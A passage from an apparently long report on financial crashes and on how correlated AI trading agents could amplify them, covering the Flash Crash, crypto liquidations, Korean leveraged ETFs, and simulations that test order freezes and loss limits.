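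The fast traders' role is harder to establish. In an earlier version of their paper, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the selling. In the published version, they emphasise that the fast traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, whereas ordinary market makers did. These findings can both be true, because always reselling within seconds is harmless when long-term buyers are waiting but adds to the selling when there are none.

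In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large E-mini sell orders that he meant to cancel. They said this had also contributed to the imbalance on 6 May. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year to fraud and to placing such orders. But according to the authorities, he had switched his program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

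Most of these explanations are compatible, because some concern the amount of selling and others concern k, the effect of each sale on the price. The fund's selling rule might have done little harm on a quiet morning, but it had no condition to slow it down when the bids ran out.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

Crypto exchanges carry out forced sales faster than stockbrokers do, usually without first asking the customer for more money. Most of their leveraged trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) shows that a trader who puts up $1,000 for a $10,000 position has nothing left after the price falls about 10%. To avoid this, the exchange's software liquidates the position (closes it by force) once the collateral drops below a set minimum.

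In a falling market, the software may not find a buyer in time. If it can only sell at 12% below the starting price, the trader has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. The exchange covers the gap from an insurance fund if it can. Otherwise it uses auto-deleveraging, which means closing other traders' profitable positions on terms that make them give up part of their profit.

Auto-deleveraging interrupts the loop because the exchange matches losers directly with winners, so no order reaches the market to push the price down. But it can also start a new round of selling. Suppose a trader owns $1 million of a coin and has a $1 million bet against it as protection. When the price collapses, the exchange may close the bet because it is winning. The trader's coins are then unprotected in a crash, and the trader may sell them.

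On 10 October 2025, the US government announced large tariffs on Chinese goods. Exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours, the largest single-day total in crypto history, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The traders' own money made up a much smaller part of that sum. The paper puts bitcoin's fall at 18% from its record high, and many smaller coins fell further. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) adds another cause, classing the event as one in which collateral lost its peg, the fixed value it was meant to keep. As that collateral lost value, traders who had posted it became more leveraged even if they made no trades.

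The best evidence on the forced sales comes from one exchange, Hyperliquid, which publishes enough data for outsiders to reconstruct what happened. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) explains that outsiders cannot do this for Binance, a larger exchange that keeps its records private. Binance has also stopped offering files of individual liquidations.

*Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026) reports that Hyperliquid liquidated $2.1 billion in 12 minutes, or about $3 million a second. This left $304.5 million of losses that the losing traders' collateral didn't cover. To fill the gap, the exchange took $704.6 million from winning traders, roughly 2.3 times what it needed. The paper gives the ratio as eight times, which doesn't follow from these totals. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) counts $2.047 billion of automatic closures that day, concentrated in five minutes from 21:16 UTC. The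 $2.1 billion and $2.047 billion totals probably overlap, since every automatic closure has a losing side and a winning side, so they should not be added together.

At that speed, traders had to rely mostly on precautions they had already taken, such as choosing lower leverage or posting extra collateral. The exchange's staff had little more time to react. The software applied the fixed, public rules for liquidation and auto-deleveraging as written. Some of the traders probably used AI, but the published records of accounts and trades don't show how anyone made decisions.

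Researchers disagree about whether anyone could have seen the crash coming. *Explainable Patterns* calls it a "black swan", an event too unusual to predict. *Slippage-at-Risk* rejects this, arguing in hindsight that the bids were visibly too thin beforehand for the amount of leverage. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) checked prices in seven crypto crashes for a pattern that often precedes sudden changes in other complex systems. It found the pattern in five of them, but not in the October 2025 crash. Comparing the bids with the leverage might therefore have given a supervisor some warning even if prices alone gave none.

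The same study describes the cascades as "subcritical", meaning that each forced sale triggers fewer than one more on average (a ratio below 1 in the formula above). Its record of individual trades begins in May 2025, so it could measure the cascade directly in only one of the seven crashes. If the result holds, a market can have record liquidations without the selling becoming self-sustaining.

### Leveraged funds that must trade every day

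Some exchange-traded funds (ETFs), funds whose shares trade like those of a company, promise a multiple of an asset's return each day. To keep the promise, the fund has to restore its leverage after every price move. With investors' money A and a target multiple L, it starts the day with an exposure of LA. After a return of r, the exposure is LA(1 + r), but the investors' money is A(1 + Lr), so the exposure should be LA(1 + Lr). The difference is what the fund must trade:

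daily rebalancing trade = L × (L − 1) × r × A

A fund with $1 billion that promises twice a share's daily return starts with $2 billion of exposure. If the share falls 10%, the fund's exposure drops to $1.8 billion and its investors' money to $800 million. Twice $800 million is $1.6 billion, so the fund sells $200 million of exposure. The forced-sale formula applies here too, with LA as the holdings, except that the fund also buys when prices rise.

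Funds that bet on a fall add to the selling. For a fund that promises minus two times the return, L × (L − 1) is −2 × −3 = 6, so after a 10% fall it has to sell $600 million for each $1 billion of investors' money. That is three times as much as the fund that bet on a rise.

South Korea provided a large-scale test of this in 2026. Eight asset managers launched 16 leveraged and inverse funds on 27 May, all tied to the shares of two chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, a Chinese business newspaper reported (李, 2026, *韩国综指大跌9.99%，全球做多三星、海力士杠杆基金跌幅超20%*). A similar fund in Hong Kong, promising twice SK hynix's daily return, had grown to HK$132 billion by 22 June. The next day, SK hynix fell 12.47%. By the formula, the Hong Kong fund had to cut its exposure by 2 × 12.47% × HK$132 billion, or about HK$33 billion (US$4.2 billion), before counting any money investors added or withdrew.

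The Hong Kong fund holds contracts with banks instead of the shares. The banks usually hold the shares to cover what they have promised to pay, so they do much of the selling. South Korea's central bank said in September that leveraged products abroad had increased such trades in Korea and had unexpected side effects, according to *한은 "레버리지 ETF 투자 급증, 주가 변동성 확대"* (한, 2026).

South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, lost 9.99% on 23 June. Rebalancing by leveraged funds can explain only part of the fall, because the funds rebalance near the 3:30 pm close (*Leveraged chip ETFs under scrutiny in Korea*, 2026) and the index was already down 8.11% when the exchange halted trading at 2:33 pm. Some traders may have sold early because they could work out what the funds would have to do later. 澎湃新闻's *获利盘回吐还是杠杆爆仓，谁成了韩国股市暴跌的加速器？* (2026), a Chinese report on the fall, also cites a drop in American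 technology shares, selling by pension funds that had previously been buying, and brokers' sales of shares held by customers who had borrowed too much.

The index lost another 16% in the two days to 29 July, setting off the year's ninth market-wide halt, TVBS's *韓股兩天暴跌16% 個股槓桿ETF釀災官方致歉* (2026) reported. It closed at 5,593.56 on 30 July, according to *Leveraged ETF fiasco weighs on Lee administration's economic team* (Lee, 2026), about 39% below its level on 22 June. Investors were also reassessing what chipmakers would earn from the AI boom, so much of this fall might have happened without the funds. In its November record, the Bank of England treats the episode as evidence that rebalancing "can amplify falls in equity prices", but does not call rebalancing the cause.

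Investors in Korea were betting on AI, but the funds themselves needed only simple multiplication to work out their trades. Their managers could not wait for a calmer day to trade, because they had promised investors a multiple of the daily return. Before the launch, officials could have refused the funds or limited their size. The head of South Korea's financial supervisor said in June that he regretted allowing them. In October he told parliament that his staff had rushed their reviews to meet another agency's policy schedule (Jun, 2026, *Rushed single-stock leveraged ETF rollout leaves questions of responsibility unanswered*).

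## When many agents rely on similar models and data

The Korean funds traded in the same direction at the same time of day because they had all made the same kind of promise. AI agents with different owners and goals may also trade together if they run on similar models or read the same news.

### Counting independent agents

Suppose 400 agents each manage a small account, and every day each agent buys or sells too much by mistake. Its errors average zero and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of $10,000. If the agents' errors are unrelated, most of them cancel out, and the total error has a standard deviation of $10,000 × √400 = $200,000. If all 400 agents make the same error each day, it is $10,000 × 400 = $4 million.

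Correlation measures how closely two agents' errors move together, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If every pair among N agents has a correlation of r, the variance of the total is 1 + (N − 1) × r times what it would be for independent agents. The group's average is then only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent agents:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

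With 400 agents and a correlation r of 0.1, the effective number of independent agents is about 10. The standard deviation of their total error is about $1.3 million, more than six times what it would be if the agents were independent. Adding more agents would hardly help, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is 10 here.

If developers halved the size of each agent's errors but left the correlation at 0.1, the total error would still be about $640,000. Removing the correlation without improving any agent would reduce it to $200,000. To achieve the same reduction without changing the correlation, developers would have to cut each agent's errors by 84%. A firm that tests only its own agent can measure the size of that agent's errors, but not their correlation with the errors of other firms' agents.

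### Where the similarity comes from

| Source of similarity | How it makes agents act alike | Would a model from another developer help? |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model | Copies of a model tend to give similar answers to similar questions | Partly |
| Overlapping training data | Different models learn the same facts and the same mistakes | Little |
| Shared prompts and designs | Owners copy the same instructions or published program | Little |
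| Same news or price feed | Agents react to the same item, whether or not it is true | Little |
| Same risk rule | Agents reach their limits after the same price move | No |
| Same cloud or model supplier | One outage or faulty update affects every customer | Yes, if it runs on a different cloud |

Several of these often occur together. Wang and Saxena compared 15 published designs for LLM trading agents and found that 12 ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. All 15 read past prices, 14 read news and 12 read company filings. The GPT-4 family is now old, and trading firms don't publish their designs, so these counts are a poor guide to what firms use today. But Wang and Saxena note that people without programming skills tend to build agents that use the same few free data feeds. They cite a stress test by Apte in which shared prompts made the actions of LLM trading agents more alike.

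People who consult the same models can also make similar decisions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of social influence on forecasters, because many people can privately consult the same source. A person who must approve an agent's sale adds little independent judgement if they ask the same model for a second opinion.

### The quantitative fund losses of August 2007

In August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds, which pick shares with statistical models, lost money at the same time on portfolios they had built separately. Many of these funds were market-neutral. They bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, meaning they borrowed and sold those shares in the hope of buying them back for less. A rise or fall in the whole market was therefore supposed to have little effect on them.

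Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple market-neutral strategy. Each day it bought the previous day's worst-performing shares and sold short the best-performing ones. In 2006, its daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52%. In 2007, it lost 1.16% on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general market fall can't explain the losses on those days.

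Many real funds used leverage and lost more. According to press reports, one Highbridge fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund had lost more than 30% in a week.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large investor quickly closed a market-neutral portfolio, perhaps because losses on credit investments had led to margin calls. Its sales pushed down shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up shares that those funds had sold short. The funds therefore lost money on both sides, and many cut their positions, which pushed prices further in the same direction. No fund needed to know what another was doing, and the models had not necessarily stopped working.

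In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) found signs in records of individual trades that the selling had begun in July and included two bursts, one of 45 minutes on 1 August and another from the opening until 1 pm on 6 August. Market makers seem to have put less money at risk from 8 August, so the remaining sales moved prices more.

Cutting risk was a reasonable response, but it increased losses. An investor in the simulated strategy who halved their positions on Thursday evening would have been down about 3.9% after the four days, while one who held on would have been down 0.9%. Nobody could be sure on Thursday that the strategy would recover on Friday, and some leveraged funds may have had no choice but to cut their positions.

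The same strategy had come through August 1998 almost unharmed, even as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. By 2007, much more money was invested in such strategies, probably with more leverage. The overlap had grown during years when the funds were mostly making money.

Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative in both papers because the evidence is indirect. In 2007, they assumed that some insiders already knew what had happened. A year later, they thought that even the people directly involved might not have understood what was happening around them. A manager could see the fund's own losses but not how closely its holdings matched those of its competitors.

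### Measuring the similarity of language models

Language models are easier to compare than hedge funds, because researchers can put the same questions to all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

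When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from Writer, an AI company with no publicly known link to that model, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

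Two firms could each switch to a better model and end up making more similar mistakes. Some of the agreement between models may come from the test questions, because good models would be marked wrong together on a misleading question or one with a wrong answer key. A multiple-choice test also leaves less room for differences than a decision about what to trade, when and how much.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, calculated the effective number of independent forecasters in simulated prediction markets. In these markets, ten copies of a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%). With 40 copies,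 the effective number was still below 1.5.

Across models from four developers, the correlation fell to 0.40. At that level, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even 400 would be equivalent to only 2.5. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also lowered the correlation, from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy.

Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In a larger model, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. Developers therefore have good reason to keep this stage, even though it makes the copies more alike. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so the errors may be more similar than they would be in forecasts of real events.

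*AI and Financial Fragility* (McClellan, 2025) compared predictions of share prices in three industries by eight models from the United States, Europe and China. The predictions were positively correlated, but good forecasts of the same price would be too. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the correlation came from shared knowledge or shared errors. The difference matters less for market stability than for forecasting, because agents that all sell need enough buyers even when they have a good reason to sell.

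*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) tracked daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models recommended either buying or selling the same share on the same day, they unanimously recommended buying in 97% of cases in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones.

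That number overstates how similarly the models reason. Three models that all recommend buying will be right or wrong together whatever their reasons, and the comparison leaves out days when one of them recommended holding. Of DeepSeek's buy and sell recommendations, 27.5% were to sell, compared with only 1.8% of Claude's. The models also shared a bias towards buying, even after a fall, which by itself would tend to support prices. The record contains no case of all three switching to selling together, which would be the dangerous event.

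### The Federal Reserve herding experiment

There is also evidence that language models copy others less than people do. In a US Federal Reserve staff paper, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Each trader got a private hint, a colour, about whether an asset's true value was high or low, and could see what earlier traders had done. A trader's hint adds information to the price only if the trader acts on it instead of copying others.

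| | Language models | Financial professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Rational decisions, based on the trader's own hint | 61–97%, depending on the version of the experiment | 46–51% |
| Decisions that relied on others' trades instead | 0–9% | About 20% |

When the models did disregard their hints, they traded against the trend. Hansen and Lee conclude that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. They averaged the results of two versions of Claude and one model each from Meta and Amazon, all now outdated.

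With extra guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did copy others when copying was profitable, though still reluctantly. This setup may be closer to real use, since a bank would probably give its agents similar guidance.

The main limit on the result is that every trader had their own hint. Agents that all read the same headline have the same hint, so if each follows it, they will all trade the same way without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee use "herding" only for copying others against one's own information, and they say they did not study the effects of many firms relying on the same model.

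Related experiments, none of them a replication, had mixed results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models usually kept prices close to the asset's underlying value, but their final results were also more alike than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that models, like people, expected recent price trends to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found large differences between models and suggests that earlier studies may have looked reassuring because they tested too few kinds of model.

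### How agents can herd less on average and still sell together

Average correlation can hide rare days when all agents do the same thing. Suppose each of 400 agents has a 10% chance of selling on an ordinary day, independently of the others, so about 40 sell. On one trading day in 250, an unusual headline makes all 400 sell. Over the long run, the correlation between any two agents' decisions is only 0.035.

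Now suppose 400 people share the same moods. Each has a 4% chance of selling on half of all days and a 16% chance on the other half. The correlation between their decisions to sell, which is the usual measure of herding, is 0.04. That is slightly higher than the agents' correlation, but only about 64 of the people sell even on a bad day. A test of the agents that covered only ordinary days would find no correlation.

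Something like this could happen with real agents. They have different instructions, holdings and schedules, which determine what each one does when the news is mixed. But a report that a company has falsified its accounts can outweigh all these differences. Wang and Saxena gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position in a share and one fake headline about it, and all three sold the whole position. They did the same when shown a fake press release from 2000 that had cut the value of Emulex, an American technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

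False news fooled markets long before LLM agents existed, as the Emulex hoax showed. In 2013, a false tweet from a hacked news account briefly erased $136 billion of share value because automated systems traded on it before anyone had checked it. LLM agents extend this problem to traders who would once have read the news hours later or not at all.

The trigger can be minor. When Hansen and Lee reversed the usual meaning of two colours, so that red stood for a high value and green for a low one, the models made very few rational decisions. If a data supplier changed a convention like this in a widely used report, agents that had tested well could misread it on the same morning. Developers could look for such weaknesses by giving many different agents the same rare input and counting how many trade in the same direction.

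### When a shared supplier fails

An outage at a shared supplier makes agents stop, rather than sell, at the same time. In a small example recorded by Zhang, the connection to Claude failed on 23 and 24 November 2026, and the two trading rules that used all three models kept running without it.

Suppose each of 400 agents is out of service one day in 100 because its supplier fails. If each agent has its own supplier and the suppliers are unrelated, about four agents are out on a typical day. If they all share one supplier, all 400 are out on one day in 100 and none on the other 99. The average is four a day in both cases, so average reliability doesn't show whether the agents are likely to fail together.

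The harm from an outage depends on what the agents were doing. If they rebalance savings accounts once a week, a day's outage may hardly matter, although any orders already waiting at an exchange stay open with no agent to change them. If they make markets, their bids can disappear. Suppose ten market makers bid for equal amounts and six rely on the same supplier. An outage at that supplier removes 60% of the bids, so each sale moves the price about 2.5 times as far. For the leveraged fund in the deeper market of the earlier example, the second forced sale would then be about 1.1 times as large as the first, instead of 0.45 times.

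Language models are still too slow for market making, so an outage is more likely to affect retail agents than market makers. A failure at OpenAI or Anthropic could stop many of Robinhood's own agents at once. When the service returned, agents that had missed the same hours of news might trade at the same time.

A backup model from another developer protects better against outages than against shared errors, because it can keep an agent running during an outage even if it makes much the same mistakes as the first model. It helps less if both models run on the same cloud, or if so many customers switch to it at once that it becomes overloaded.

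Suppliers can also change the behaviour of many agents without stopping any of them, for example by releasing a faulty update. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) treats this as a shock common to every agent built on the model. In the paper's mathematical model, using more agents spreads out the risks specific to each one, but the risk from the shared AI model remains however many there are. This resembles the ceiling of 1/r on the effective number. The result is compatible with the herding experiment, which Lee also co-wrote, because that experiment concerns copying rather than shared dependence.

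Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this remaining risk and that dependence on any single model must be limited in advance. Their numbers are only illustrative, and their argument assumes that some harmful actions take effect before any review can catch them. That assumption fits an instant payment better than an unfilled order to sell stock.

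## Simulated markets with AI traders

Agents that sell together cause a crash only if buyers can't absorb their shares fast enough. Researchers can't test this by running hundreds of similar agents on a real exchange, so they build small markets in software and have the agents trade there.

### How a simulated market works

An agent-based market is a program in which many simulated traders each follow their own rule and their combined orders set the price. Value traders buy when the price is below what the asset is worth and sell when it is above. Random noise represents people who trade for unrelated reasons. A price-impact rule turns the orders into a new price:

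price change = price impact × (shares bought − shares sold) + noise

In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, the asset is worth $100 and each share sold lowers the price by $0.0004, so net sales of 1,000 shares in one second lower it by 40 cents. The value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. If someone keeps selling 200 shares a second, the price falls until the value traders are also buying 200 a second, which happens at $97.50. The depth of a fall therefore depends mostly on how fast the sellers sell:

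price fall in dollars ≈ shares sold per second / 80

Researchers first run a simulated market without AI agents, then rerun it with increasing numbers of them, using the same random noise each time. Any difference between two matched runs must come from the agents. Researchers can remove fast traders from a simulation by changing one setting, which they cannot do with a real event such as the 2010 crash.

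The results depend on settings the researchers chose. In this example, the value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar. If they bought 160, the same sales would lower the price half as much.

### When AI traders keep prices close to value

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in a single asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. A market maker quoted prices, and noise traders placed random orders. The researchers then replaced more and more of the noise traders with copies of one language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Over 100 rounds, each agent saw recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value.

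The price stayed closer to the true value as the share of LLM agents grew. The average gap without noise traders was $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively, at about 1.5 shares for each dollar of mispricing, compared with 1.15 for Sonnet. The agents all bought or sold together, which helped because they were right. Ross and colleagues add that LLM agents made the most unstable moments worse, though they improved the average.

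These agents received the asset's approximate value from the program, an advantage that real investors lack. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, the traders could calculate the value themselves. The asset paid an average of 0.7 each period (0.4 or 1 with equal probability) and cash earned 5%, so the asset was worth 0.7 / 0.05 = 14. This is a classic experiment, and a model's training data may have included descriptions of it.

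Even so, agents did not always trade at the asset's value. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, prices rose well above that value, which was 14, and then fell back, whether all the agents ran on one model or several models competed. *Machine Spirits* links such bubbles to models that extrapolate price trends aggressively but are not capable enough to rely on the asset's value. The more capable GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very near that value.

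In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had eight agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, trade a share worth $28 through an order book. When the price started at $14, it climbed towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Two agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, and none could sell short, which may explain much of the difference.

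Lopez-Lira also found that the agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. An agent told to follow trends would keep buying an overpriced share that was still rising. The stability of a market with many such agents would therefore depend partly on the instructions their owners gave them. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could make agents trade alike without coordination.

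### When the shared information is wrong

Ross and colleagues then varied the market commentary that the agents read. Each agent received eight comments in every round. In one version, the comments mixed good and bad news. In the other, all eight said that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower one.

With mixed commentary, the agents still kept the price closer to the true value than noise traders did, and every order they placed pushed it in the right direction. With misleading commentary, the average gap between the price and the true value grew as LLM agents replaced noise traders, and it was five to seven times as large in a market of only LLM agents as in a market of only noise traders.

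For example, when the value jumped from $100 to $120, an agent that believed the $120 estimate was 25% too high would have put the value at $96 and sold at $100, when it should have bought. The LLM agents all read the same eight comments, so their mistakes added up, whereas noise traders ignore commentary and their mistakes mostly cancel out.

By one measure, the misleading commentary affected Sonnet, the most capable model, the most. Only 42% of its orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the comparison covers only three models with three runs per setting, and the commentary increased price volatility less for Sonnet than for the other two. The comments also told the agents what to do, and a more capable model may simply be better at following instructions, which would fit Lopez-Lira's finding.

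A separate experiment provides broader evidence that capable models behave alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations and removed the part of each order explained by the gap between price and value. The more capable two models were, the more similar their remainders were, and whether they came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging the orders of many models could remove only about half of the variance in these remainders, so even a large number of models would reduce it only about as much as two independent ones.

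Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are much weaker evidence than 21 independent measurements would be. The researchers also did not test a market that mixed several models. The experiments show that capable models share habits, and that shared false information can turn a helpful group of agents into a harmful one. They only weakly suggest that better models make the harm worse.

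### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

In Ross and colleagues' market, the price responds to the average order per trader, so ten times as many agents would not move it any further. Wang and Saxena's price rule adds all the orders together, so it can be used to measure how many sellers a market can absorb.

They first measured how three models trade: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. They sent each model 324 requests that described a stock, its recent price and a holding of 300 shares. Half of the requests included a false, unsourced headline that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole holding.

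Without the headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had just fallen 6% and the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was making a loss.

Wang and Saxena then built simulated agents that bought and sold with these measured frequencies. Each agent managed 300 shares and made one decision every 240 seconds, which is how long a popular academic trading agent took to decide. The agents' turns were spread over that time. An agent that sold put all 300 shares into one order. The researchers ran the market 50 times for each setting and counted any fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash.

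On its own, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. The crash rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Crash rates for Luna and Gemini were within eight percentage points of these.

The agents needed surprisingly few shares to do this. Two hundred of them own 60,000 shares, and a steady seller could sell twice that many over ten minutes while lowering the price by only 2.6%. If the agents sold evenly over 240 seconds, or 250 shares a second, the price would fall by about 3% under the formula above. The simulated fall was larger partly because the shares arrived in lumps of 300 and partly because each share moved the price up to five times as much in volatile moments. When Wang and Saxena removed this increase, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 still crashed the market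 every time.

In a test of whether measured frequencies were a fair substitute for the real model, Luna itself made every agent's decisions in the ten minutes after the headline. The market crashed in nine of ten runs with 200 agents and in all five runs with 400, the same results as with the measured frequencies.

### Crashes without false news

Agents that sell when prices fall can also turn an ordinary sale into a crash. The steady seller who lowered the price by 2.6% caused a flash crash in 32% of runs with 200 DeepSeek agents and in 94% with 300. Gemini agents led to crashes less often, in 58% of runs even with 600 agents, because they bought some of the falling shares. Luna agents made no difference because they ignored price changes. A model like Luna can't deepen a crash that others have started, though it can still start one after a headline.

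In the harshest test, an outside seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes. Without agents, the price fell 9.2%. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%, while 400 of them deepened it to 17.3% and 800 to 23.7%. With 400 agents, the agents' owners ended up 6.9% worse off than an investor who had held on.

The crash deepened to 35.9% when the 400 agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240. If all of them sold within one 240-second cycle, they would sell 500 shares a second, which would add about six percentage points to the fall according to the formula. If they all sold within 60 seconds, they would sell 2,000 shares a second, which could add as much as 25 points. A single agent gains by selling before the others, but it loses that advantage when every agent becomes faster.

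### Testing limits on the agents

Wang and Saxena tested four limits, none of which depends on the language model's judgement:

- **Order freeze:** software blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute.
- **Hard loss limit:** an agent must stop trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and it can never hold more than 300 shares.
- **Second news source:** an agent may act on a headline only if another source confirms it.
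- **US exchange pause:** the exchange stops trading for five minutes if the price stays at the edge of a 5% band around its recent average for 15 seconds.

The table gives the average deepest fall in price with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Limit | False headline | Steady seller | Large outside sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without limits | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
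| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second news source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and hard loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The order freeze worked in all three cases because it reacted to the first sharp fall and blocked later orders. The loss limit was slower to help after the headline because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Checking a second source prevented the headline crash completely but did nothing when agents were reacting to prices. The check also has to work nearly every time, because 88% of runs crashed when it failed for half of the 400 agents.

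The exchange never paused trading in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, so the recent average fell along with the price, and the price never stayed at the edge of the band long enough to trigger a pause. In runs with the large outside sale, trading paused about twice per run. This reduced the damage, but the agents still added to it.

Software that freezes orders can mistake ordinary trading for the start of a crash. In a calm hour, the freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A looser trigger reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5. Real prices jump for many more reasons than simulated ones, so a real broker would probably have to accept more false alarms or a looser trigger.

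A freeze could trap investors when the bad news is true. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the asset's real value by 8%. Without limits, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and the agents' owners would have done better to hold. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. This result depends on value traders who know the new value at once. If a company's accounts turn out to be false, it may take days for anyone to know what its shares are worth, and an investor who can't sell may lose much more.

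### Why stopping worked better than selling

Wang and Saxena also replaced the hard loss limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold, so that a losing agent sold its shares instead of stopping. The price then fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

Stop-losses trigger between an agent's turns, so the first agents to lose 3% sell at once, which lowers the price for everyone else. More agents then reach 3% and sell, until few are left. The value traders have no time to respond. If all 400 agents sold their combined 120,000 shares in the same second, the price rule would lower the price by 120,000 × $0.0004 = $48, before counting the rise in price impact per share.

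The order freeze could not prevent this because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the large outside sale, all 150 runs collapsed even when the freeze was on. An agent that stops trading also takes a loss, but it does not add to the losses of others.

Real stop-loss orders would probably be more spread out, because investors choose different levels and buy at different prices. Still, such orders added to the selling in the Flash Crash. Also, only investors who own their shares outright can stop. None of Wang and Saxena's agents borrowed money, so none faced a forced sale.

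### Automatic risk rules across a whole market

A crash in one share does not necessarily bring down the whole market. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) simulated 20 large American shares, using price movements from 1990 to 2022, with AI advisers that managed money for many clients. Half of the advisers reduced their clients' holdings when volatility rose, and 30% of the advisers halved their clients' holdings after a 15% loss. The advisers' opinions came from statistical formulas, not language models. Kohli based the similarity between advisers on Ross and colleagues' measurements, so the simulation does not independently confirm those measurements.

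Kohli measured how far the advisers' own trades lowered the average share price in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The drop was about 1.4% when they managed 5% of the market and about 2.2% when they managed 15%. Moving every client to the same AI model did not increase the drop. Advisers that shared an opinion mostly moved money from one share to another, which could crowd a single share but hardly affected the average. The drop came from the risk rules, which triggered sales of everything for cash at the same time.

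Spreading clients across more AI companies therefore changed almost nothing. Kohli reduced the figure by 63% by giving clients different risk thresholds, spreading their trades over several days and limiting the advisers' share of trading. The number of AI companies did matter a great deal when one company's model misread the news. The average share price fell by 1.05% when 80% of advisers used that model, compared with 0.19% when 10% did.

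Nagaraj and Lee argue for limiting dependence on any single model. Such a limit protects against one supplier's error but, given these results, not against many different models that follow the same risk rule.

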